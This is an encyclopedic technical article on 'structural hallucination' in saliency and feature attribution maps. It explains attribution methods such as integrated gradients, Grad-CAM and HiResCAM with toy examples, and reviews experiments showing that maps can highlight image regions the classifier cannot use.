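# Structural hallucination in saliency and feature attribution maps

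## What a saliency map claims and what "no causal role" can mean

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a picture that explains one chosen output of a machine-learning model. It gives each pixel (or small patch) of the input image a score for how much it mattered to that output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image. When a network labels a photograph "dog" and the heat map highlights the dog's head, the natural reading is that the network found its evidence there. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" as other names for a saliency map.

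People most want saliency maps where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) imagine a patient whom ten AI doctors diagnose with stomach cancer. Before agreeing to chemotherapy, most patients would want to see the cancer on the scan.

A saliency map can highlight pixels that played no causal role in the model's output, and a viewer who cannot see inside the network will assume the model used them. Whether to trust a map to show which pixels the model used therefore depends on what a score means and what it means for a pixel to play no causal role, neither of which is as obvious as it sounds.

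### Four ways to score a pixel

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) put the common methods into one notation. A classifier takes the pixel values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. This score is usually the logit, the network's output for a class before the softmax turns all the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution method takes the image and one class, and returns one number for each pixel value, $R_1, \dots, R_N$. The same photograph therefore has a different map for "dog" than for "cat".

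- **Plain gradient:** $R_i = \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score would rise if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter. The original saliency maps take the absolute value, which hides whether the pixel raises or lowers the score.
- **Gradient times input:** $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, the same rate multiplied by the pixel's actual value.
- **Integrated gradients:** $R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha$. The user picks a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often plain black, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image.
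- **Occlusion:** $R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$, the drop in the score when pixel $i$ goes to zero and everything else stays.

*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide for newcomers, describes integrated gradients as the cumulative sensitivity of the network to a pixel along that line. The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up exactly to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Occlusion is the easiest of the four to interpret, but it needs a fresh run of the network for every pixel, so people cover whole patches instead. The map then depends a good deal on the patch size. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over one photograph, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the bigger squares.

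The plain gradient measures how the output would change if an input changed, while the other three methods measure how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global, and they illustrate the difference with two investments that produce a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would account for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, which reverses the ranking. A person looking at a heat map nearly always wants the global attribution, which a plain gradient map does not provide.

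### A network with three pixels

A very small network is enough to make the two answers collide. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper behind integrated gradients, used the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. Add a second pixel with a plain weight of 2, and a third pixel with no connection to anything:

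$$f(x) = [1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1)] + 2x_2$$

The output is 1 for the image $x = (2, 0, 5)$ and 0 for the black baseline $(0, 0, 0)$. Pixel 1 alone accounts for the difference.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $x_1 = 2$ the first term is flat, so its gradient is zero and misses pixel 1. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) works through the one-pixel version and finds that multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, since zero times two is still zero. The map here is therefore blank, even though the output rose from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients recovers the pixel because it averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second,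 so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives pixel 1 an attribution of 1.

Pixel 2 is the relevant case for hallucination. It is the only bright spot in the gradient map, but it is black in the input image, so removing it by setting it to zero changes nothing. Anyone who read the map as a picture of the evidence would point to an empty pixel and overlook the one that produced the output.

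Researchers usually test for such errors with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes pixels from the map's highest-ranked to its lowest and records how the model's score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order. A steep curve counts in the map's favour, and researchers grade the map by the area under the curve. On the three-pixel network, the ranking from integrated gradients removes pixel 1 first, which immediately drops the output from 1 to 0, while the gradient's ranking removes pixel 2 first, which doesn't change the output.

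The tests measure faithfulness, the agreement between the map and what the output depends on, but only relative to one way of removing a pixel. Images with holes in them may also look unlike anything the network trained on, which is a serious problem in practice. The tests can also favour different maps depending on how many pixels have been deleted. Ancona and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and compared two maps for a zero. Integrated gradients put high scores on the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. To a person the first map looks better, since the empty middle is a good clue for a zero. When they deleted pixels one at a time, following the occlusion ranking had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking did. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but several together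 do.

### The senses of "no causal role"

The claim that a pixel "had nothing to do with" the output can mean at least four things, and the three-pixel network has examples of most of them.

Pixel 3 is *disconnected*: the output does not depend on it for any image. This is the strongest sense of "no causal role", and a map that colours such a pixel is wrong. The sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed includes a clause for this case. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) restates the clause as a requirement that a variable's attribution be zero if changing the variable does not affect the network. Many methods satisfy this easily. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. If every path contains a zero weight, every product is zero. This holds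 even if the method replaces the slopes with other numbers, as layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT do (both send a "relevance" score backwards from the output to the pixels by modified rules).

However, a pixel can be connected to the output and still have no effect on it. Adding $\text{ReLU}(x_3) - \text{ReLU}(x_3)$ to the function above leaves the output unchanged for every image, and the true gradient for pixel 3 is still zero because the $+1$ and $-1$ cancel. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of getting sharper maps, discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, so it would keep the $+1$, drop the $-1$, and highlight pixel 3. The same rule can also miss an input that matters. In a counterexample from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output falls as a second input rises, but guided backpropagation gives that input a score of zero for every possible image.

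Pixel 1 is *locally inert*, meaning that its gradient is zero at this particular image. Small changes to it do nothing, but switching it off removes the entire output. Integrated gradients therefore correctly colours pixel 1 here, and the fact that a map colours a locally inert pixel is only weak grounds for criticising it.

A pixel is *interventionally inert* if replacing it with any value from a stated set leaves the output unchanged. Whether a pixel is inert therefore depends on the set. Pixel 1 is inert if the replacements are all values of 1 or more, and decisive if they include 0. Pixel 2 is inert if the only replacement is 0, because it is already 0, but replacing it with 1 raises the output from 1 to 3. If the user had chosen a baseline in which pixel 2 is white (value 1), integrated gradients and occlusion would both have scored it at $-2$, a strong negative contribution. The conclusion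 that the gradient map highlighted an irrelevant pixel thus assumes that black means "absent". This is often reasonable, but less so when the darkness of a region is the clue. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can miss this clue, because the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero for every black pixel, however the network uses that pixel.

These senses can't all be ranked from weak to strong. A disconnected pixel is inert in every other sense too, but pixel 1 is locally inert and still matters when replaced by zero, while the reverse is true of pixel 2.

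A pixel can also be *inert for one class only*. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the cat's whiskers may raise the cat score without affecting the dog score. If the dog map highlights the whiskers, it highlights pixels that the network uses, but not for the dog score. Whether they are inert for "dog" depends on whether the map explains the logit or the probability. Suppose that there are only these two classes and both logits are 2, so each class has a probability of 50%. If erasing the cat lowers its logit to 0 and leaves the dog logit at 2, the dog *probability* still rises to about 88%. The same effect appears in an image from *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), where a cell containing cat features received less spurious credit for "dog" than neutral cells did because the model ended in a softmax.

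A saliency map's claim concerns the network's output, not the true label, though people often confuse the two. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish cues that cause the label, such as the body of the car in a picture of a car, from spurious cues that only correlate with it in the data, such as the highway behind the car. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent a network from relying on the highway. If the network does rely on it, a map that highlights the highway is correct, because those pixels had a causal role in the output, and the fault is in the model. A map that highlighted the car's body instead would look right to the viewer but misrepresent what the network used. Faithfulness to the network is therefore different from localisation, which is the agreement between a map and the region that a person has marked as the object. Ancona and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye favours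 methods that match human expectation, possibly over methods that reflect the network more closely.

### Two pixels, either of which will do

The discussion so far treats pixels one at a time, but networks combine them, and this treatment fails when pixels are redundant. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of pixels 1 and 2 is on, which a network can compute as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and suppose both are on. Removing either pixel alone leaves the output at 1, so each is interventionally inert on its own (and locally inert, since the function is flat there). Removing both reduces the output to 0.

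Occlusion scores this image $(0, 0)$, so neither pixel appears to matter. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, which credits each pixel with half the output even though removing it alone would change nothing. Scores that correctly describe removing one pixel at a time must both be 0, and scores that correctly describe removing both together must add up to 1. No pair of scores can do both, because one number per pixel cannot represent interactions between pixels, so neither method's result is a bug. Ancona and colleagues prove the general version. They require the scores of any $n$ pixels to add up to the change in output when all $n$ are removed, and show that the methods listed above that answer the global question meet this requirement for every $n$ only when the model behaves linearly.

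In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built 21 small datasets from logical gates (AND, OR and exclusive-or), where the correct reasoning is known. Most of the inputs fed the gates, and a separate block had no bearing on the answer. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers and applied 14 attribution methods, using only the networks that reached 100% accuracy for their main results. Then they counted the samples in which an input needed for the answer scored lower than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. This happened in 24.6% of samples for integrated gradients, the best method, and in 52.6% for the worst, Grad-CAM++, a variant of the widely used Grad-CAM. No method consistently captured all the needed information in any of the logical settings, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had particular trouble when the information was redundant, as in the OR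 above.

These figures are large, even though the experimenters chose, for each method, whichever of three ways of treating negative scores gave the fewest errors. "Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the logical rule. A network can answer every question correctly while its raw output still varies slightly with inputs that the rule ignores, and Schwenke and Atzmueller think that theirs probably did. Some of the errors they counted may therefore reflect a real, if pointless, dependence. Separating those cases from true errors would require replacing the irrelevant inputs and checking whether the network's output changes. The inputs were also short strings of symbols rather than images, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a map of a photograph is wrong.

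### Hallucinated regions

A *hallucinated region*, then, is a part of the input that an attribution map highlights although it had no causal role in the output that the map explains, where whoever makes the charge has to say which sense of "no role" is at stake. (The word has a wider use as well: in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) a "hallucinated saliency map" is one that a method draws for a concept absent from the image.)

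The definition is simple to apply to disconnected pixels, but the OR example shows that interventional inertness needs a more careful definition. If a map highlighted only pixel 1, which is sufficient for the output, it would be odd to call that a hallucination just because pixel 2 is also sufficient. Testing the region only as a whole can also mislead. If the output is $x_1 - x_2$ and both pixels are on, removing both leaves the output at 0, although removing either one changes it. A safer test would count a pixel as inert only if removing it never changes the output, whichever *other* pixels are also missing. With $N$ pixels, that means checking $2^{N-1}$ combinations for each pixel, which is infeasible by brute force for a real photograph. Practical tests therefore sample a few replacements, and they can wrongly report a hallucination if the sample misses a case where the pixel matters.

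"Highlights" also needs a definition. On the strict reading, a map highlights a region if the region overlaps the map's *support*, the set of pixels with nonzero scores. Many maps would then highlight irrelevant inputs, since Schwenke and Atzmueller report that many methods gave such inputs scores above zero. On a looser reading, the region must be bright enough for a viewer to notice, which depends on the colour scale. Software that stretches each map to its own maximum will show some pixels in red even when all the scores are tiny.

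The error also occurs in methods that don't use gradients. Some methods cover random parts of the image many times and credit each cell with the model's average score while that cell was visible. If a patch of bare wall happens to be visible whenever the dog's head is, it gets credit that belongs to the head. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* calls this "saliency misattribution" and finds that the gap between relevant and irrelevant cells shrinks the more often they appear together. Occluding one pixel at a time avoids this problem, since an inert pixel then scores exactly zero, but it does have the OR problem.

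In research on saliency maps, the phrase "structural hallucination" comes from *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026), an April 2026 preprint that claims a theorem of "zero structural hallucination" for a method of turning a network's internal signals back into pictures. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026) instead uses the phrase for generated text whose relations between people, concepts or citations do not match those in a reference source.

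## Grad-CAM highlights a part of the image the network cannot see

Nobody can test every replacement in a real photograph, so Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an image classifier in which the bottom quarter of the image has no path to the output. They applied eight attribution methods to its predictions, and seven highlighted the bottom of the image.

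The best known of the seven is Grad-CAM, and the error comes from one line of its arithmetic.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply new filters to the earlier maps, and the maps shrink along the way. The layers after the last convolution form the network's head, which turns the final feature maps into class scores.

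Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expected the last convolutional layer to be the best place to look for an explanation, since its maps respond to things like object parts but still keep the rough layout of the image. Take a class score $S_c$ and the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$, each with $Z$ cells. The method then has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of $S_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
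2. Average the gradient over all the cells of a map, which gives one weight per map: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Multiply each whole map by its weight and add the results: $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$.
4. Apply ReLU, which keeps only the evidence in favour of the class.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation.

For VGG-16, an older but still common network, step 4 produces a 14 by 14 grid from a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the same procedure.

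### Where the error enters

The averaging in step 2 discards information about which cells in a feature map affect the score. Suppose a single feature map has two cells with activations $(1, 2)$. The head gives the first cell a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 0, so the score is $4 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 2 = 4$. The gradient is $(4, 0)$ and its average is 2. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by 2 and returns $(2, 4)$. The second cell is twice as bright as the first, even though the first produced the entire score.

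Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed a simple repair. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies the gradient and the feature map cell by cell:

$$\text{HiResCAM} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. (A ReLU follows, as in Grad-CAM.) In the example this gives $(4 \cdot 1,\ 0 \cdot 2) = (4, 0)$, which is correct. It is the "gradient times input" method from the list of basic methods, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels.

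Changing the head while keeping the activations at $(1, 2)$ shows how much the average hides:

| What the head does | Gradient | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first cell only | (4, 0) | 4 | (2, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Averages the cells, then multiplies by 4 | (2, 2) | 6 | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Adds the first cell, subtracts the second | (4, −4) | −4 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |

Grad-CAM returns the same map for the first two heads, although one ignores the second cell and the other gets most of its score from it. The map can therefore highlight a cell that has no effect on the score. It can also miss a cell that matters. In the third row, the positive and negative gradients cancel, so the map is blank even though the first cell raises the score by 4.

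The second row also shows when the fault disappears. Many networks end in global average pooling, where the head replaces each feature map with its average and multiplies that average by a weight $w_k$. Every cell of the map then has the same gradient, $w_k / Z$, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same picture for these networks when applied at the last convolutional layer. Both agree with class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, which uses the weights $w_k$ directly. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples of such networks, so a large share of the networks that people explain avoid this error.

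Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a head with a single fully connected layer, in which every cell of every map has its own weight. The score is a weighted sum of the cells plus a constant, and the gradient is the list of weights, so HiResCAM's value for a cell (before the ReLU) is the amount that cell adds to the score. They claim no guarantee for either method when the head has several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16. The ReLUs between those layers can make the gradient zero, as in the three-pixel network, so a cell that mattered gets a value of zero.

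They also tried to measure the error, on two networks whose heads they had altered to avoid average pooling. The distance between the map and the "locations the model used" was zero for HiResCAM in all 20 object classes, and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. They defined the true locations by the same weighted sum that HiResCAM computes, so the zeros add no evidence beyond the proof. The Grad-CAM distances show that the two methods differ noticeably on trained networks and real photographs. Crowd workers who compared the maps for 250 images mostly found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as the bigger one in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14%, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%.

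### A classifier with a wall in it

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network that cannot use part of the image, which settles the question of what the network "used" that an altered head leaves open. They started from VGG-16 and removed its last pooling step, which left 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells in front of the first fully connected layer. In that layer, they held every weight from the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. The convolutional layers still process the bottom of the image, so the feature maps respond to whatever is there, but nothing in those nine rows affects the network's output.

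The nine rows of cells that the head does not use make up 64% of the grid, but the part of the image that cannot affect the output is much smaller, because each cell responds to a window of pixels far larger than its own 16 by 16 block. The fifth row of cells, the last that the head uses, sits over pixel rows 65 to 80 but responds to pixels as far down as row 170. Only the 54 pixel rows below that, 24% of the image, have no path to the output.

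The masked network classifies images reasonably well. After training on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, and its top five predictions included the correct label for 87.0%. The same network without the mask reached 71.5% and 90.4%. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the drop in accuracy is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

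They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image per animal class. Every image has an animal above the boundary and another of the same kind below it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the images so that one animal fell mostly within the unseen strip. These images look less like collages than the STACK-MIX ones.

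| Method | Unseen strip, STACK-MIX | Unseen strip, STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each figure is 100 times the norm of the map inside the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) divided by the norm of the whole map, so it isn't a percentage of the highlighted area. A map that coloured the whole image evenly would score about 49, because the strip is 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's 22.7 is less than half of that, and means that about 5% of the map's total squared value lies in the strip. EigenCAM's maps put slightly more weight on the unseen strip than an even colouring would. The results vary considerably between images, with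 a spread of 13.4 around Grad-CAM's average on STACK-MIX.

Two of the methods in the table, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and weights the map by the resulting drop in the score. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask over the image and bases the map's weight on the network's score for the masked image. Both methods measure the effect of an intervention, but they still highlight the strip about as much as Grad-CAM does. Like Grad-CAM, they give each feature map a single weight. If a "fur" map gets a high weight because of the fur above the boundary, the fur below the boundary is highlighted too.

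HiResCAM avoids this because the gradient is exactly zero in the nine masked rows. (The masked network has three fully connected layers, so Draelos and Carin's theorem does not cover it, but a path of zero weights is enough.)

### What enlargement adds

HiResCAM's perfect score doesn't count the opposite error, which is leaving out pixels that can affect the output. For every image, its enlarged map is blank from row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the picture, but only 24% is disconnected. The pixels from row 89 to row 170 can change the output through the large windows of the cells above them.

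The cause is the enlargement step, which all eight methods share. It assigns each cell's value to the block of pixels directly under the cell, with some smoothing at the edges, as though the cell had responded only to that block. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable because convolutional networks preserve the layout of the image. That is roughly true, but a cell near the boundary may be responding to something 80 pixels further down. Enlargement can also produce false highlights, because it highlights the cell's own block even when the cell responded to another part of its window. HiResCAM's guarantee that it highlights only the locations the model used therefore applies to cells of the last feature maps, not to pixels.

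### The theorem

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM is positive in the unseen region on average, for a much simpler network at the start of training. The assumptions are:

- The image is greyscale. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters of size $k \times k$, a ReLU, a max-pooling step and one linear layer.
- The linear layer's weights from the lower half of the pooled maps are zero.
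- All the filter values and the remaining weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.
- There are more than 20 filters.

Let the feature maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, with $h'$ even, and let $m$ be the patch of the image to which cell $(i,j)$ responds. Then the expected Grad-CAM value of the cell satisfies

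$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{GradCAM}_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\; \lVert m \rVert_2$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the patch is not completely black, and it does not depend on whether the cell lies in the half that the linear layer uses.

In this network, the weight $\alpha_k$ of a feature map is an average of random linear weights, so it is normally distributed around zero. Once the filters are fixed, the sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}$ is also normally distributed around zero, with some standard deviation $s$. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives each cell a positive expected value of $s / \sqrt{2\pi}$. The rest of the proof puts a lower bound on $s$, and the number 20 comes from the inequality used in that step. The expected value is also positive with fewer filters, but the bound is then uninformative.

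This makes the theorem weaker than it sounds. Nobody would expect a sensible explanation from a network with random weights, and the positive average comes from the ReLU rather than from anything the network has learned. The theorem does show that the highlights can appear without unusual training or a contrived image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that networks in some regimes stay close to their initial weights, but the evidence about trained networks comes from the masked VGG.

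They also defend the single linear layer as the dominant design since ResNet. This is only partly right, because a ResNet averages each feature map before the linear layer. The network in the theorem instead gives every position its own weight, which is the case where Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients does harm. They leave ResNet-like networks to future work.

An earlier experiment comes closer to that case. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each its own classification head, with no connections from the other three. They ran this test, called DiFull, on VGG19 and ResNet152. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, which exposes any method that simply highlights class-related features. In the example they print, Grad-CAM highlights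 the butterfly in the bottom-right corner, although no pixel there can have influenced the output. As with the stacked animals, this happens because the head pools only part of the grid and no longer averages over all positions. Rao and colleagues concede that they constructed this setting and that it differs from networks in normal use. An unmodified ResNet pools over the whole image, so no quarter is disconnected.

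### Grad-CAM as a coarse locator

Defenders of Grad-CAM can reply that nobody should read it at the level of pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues called their result a "coarse localization map" from the beginning, and they had evidence that it was a useful one. On VGG-16, boxes drawn around the brightest region missed the labelled object, or had the wrong label, for 56.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on the plain gradient. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps was 0.254, better than the 0.168 of guided backpropagation. (It is still a low correlation.)

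A saliency map can help reveal bias in training data even if it lacks sharp edges. In the Grad-CAM paper's most persuasive example, researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training photographs turned out to be heavily skewed by gender. After the researchers added photographs of male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

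More recent tests also favour coarse maps. *NObSP* (2026) compared CAM-type methods on six datasets and four networks by deleting contiguous patches instead of single pixels. Grad-CAM had the highest average score at 0.606 (higher is better), followed by Grad-CAM++ at 0.597 and EigenCAM at 0.572. In an earlier version of the evaluation that altered individual pixels, every method scored near zero, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between single pixels and the coarse grid. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM beat the sharper Grad-CAM++ on both the deletion test (0.081 against 0.110, lower is better) and the insertion test (0.888 against 0.774, higher is better). The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the area around it, while the Grad-CAM++ maps covered only the fingers. The network apparently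 used the whole hand.

This defence does not fully explain the masked network's heat maps. If blur were the only problem, the false highlights would stay close to the boundary of the unseen strip. But the strip is 54 pixels high, more than three cells of the grid, and the heat maps that Taimeskhanov and colleagues print show colour well inside it. Even a coarse locator should correctly show which of two animals the network used.

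The answer also depends on what the map is supposed to locate. If someone wants to find the dogs in a picture, a map that highlights both is a good one. When Draelos and Carin used the two methods to localise objects, Grad-CAM's outlines overlapped slightly better on average with the hand-drawn ones (31.8% against 29.1% on one network, 29.4% against 28.9% on the other). But if someone wants to know which dog produced the label, the second highlight is false, and it will look more convincing the better Grad-CAM is at finding dogs.

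Good deletion scores would not rule out this error. If the brightest pixels lie on the animal, which the network does use, removing them makes the class score collapse early in the test. The class score is already low when the test reaches the moderately bright pixels in the unseen strip, so the curve barely shows that removing them has no effect. A method can therefore do well on average and still highlight a region with no connection to the output.

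The defence is strongest for networks with global average pooling, where the fault does not arise at the last layer. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that the faithfulness of CAM-type methods is inconsistent across architectures. This inconsistency would be expected if the head matters this much, but the survey does not test that explanation.

### CAM's own problems

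*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) criticises the original CAM even on the networks it was designed for, which use average pooling. In these networks, CAM's map for a class is a grid of local scores whose average is the class's logit. Software then sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, so local scores of $(1, 3)$ for "dog" display as $(0.33, 1)$. Subtracting 1 from every local score of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the scores for "dog" become $(0, 2)$, which display as $(0, 1)$. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore get different maps.

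Rescaling the map by its minimum and maximum removes this problem, but CAM still gives zero to any cell with a negative (or the lowest) local score, even though such a cell can affect the output. Kim and colleagues also object that the scores do not add up to the class probability. This objection is weaker if one wants to explain the logit, because the local scores average to it.

The alternative, CALM, trains the network to predict the class jointly with the location of the decisive cue. A cell's score is the probability that both the cue is in that cell and the class is correct, so the scores sum to the class probability. However, users have to train a different network, which is less accurate. The locations are also still cells of a feature map, so the enlargement problem remains.

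### Follow-ups

Two of the three researchers behind the masked network later questioned the axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the sensitivity axiom's clause for disconnected pixels, which Grad-CAM breaks, is too restrictive when combined with completeness and linearity (the requirement that attributions for a sum of models add up). Any smooth attribution method that satisfies all three must equal gradient times input plus a remainder whose size depends on how curved the model is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple functions.

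Dropping the axiom again allows the kind of error that their earlier experiment exposed, at least in this version of the framework. In their introductory example with two inputs, the score of the first input is the model's output averaged over all values of the second. If the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$ on the range from 0 to 1, the first input has no effect on the output, yet its score is $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

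Some researchers have adopted the cell-by-cell weighting for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) repeats the criticism that Grad-CAM loses spatial information through averaging, and uses a cell-by-cell method called Seg-XRes-CAM as a baseline. It notes that earlier work checked such methods only by eye, without altering the image to test them.

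There is much less evidence about vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Zeroing the head's weights for some patches would not disconnect them from the output, because their content can still reach it through other patches. A fair copy of the masked experiment would also have to block the exchange between patches. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a vision transformer, the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP (a model that matches images with text). They argue that gradient and activation maps do not directly measure the causal relation between regions and outputs, and search for the decisive regions by masking the image instead. But they do not list Grad-CAM among their baselines for image classification, so their results do not show how often it highlights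 patches that a transformer did not use.

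## Maps that do not follow the model: randomised weights and shifted logits

Exposing Grad-CAM's false highlights took a specially trained network, but two other checks work on any ordinary classifier. The first randomises the network's weights until its outputs change. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining those outputs. The second shifts the network's logits in a way that leaves every predicted probability unchanged. If the map changes anyway, it depends on something that has no bearing on the prediction. Popular methods have failed each check, though critics dispute how much failing the first one proves.

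### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made the randomised-weights check standard. It showed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical routine that marks sharp changes in an image without using a model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a heat map may therefore conclude that the network relied on the bird, even though the outline was already in the photograph.

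The main test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, randomisation starts with the layer that produces the class scores and works down one block at a time until no learned weights remain. After each step, the experimenter compares the new map with the original. Another version randomises only one layer.

In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't depend on the relation between images and labels. They give the example of an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, which would have explained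 nothing about the diagnosis.

They ran the tests on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation between the pixel scores of the two maps, ignoring their signs
- the same correlation with the signs kept
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches
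- the correlation between the two maps' histograms of local edge directions

The plain gradient map changed substantially when the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM as passing this test. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a junco in a photograph was still recognisable in the map after several blocks had random weights. The correlation with the original map stayed high if signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, where the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there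 whatever the gradient is.

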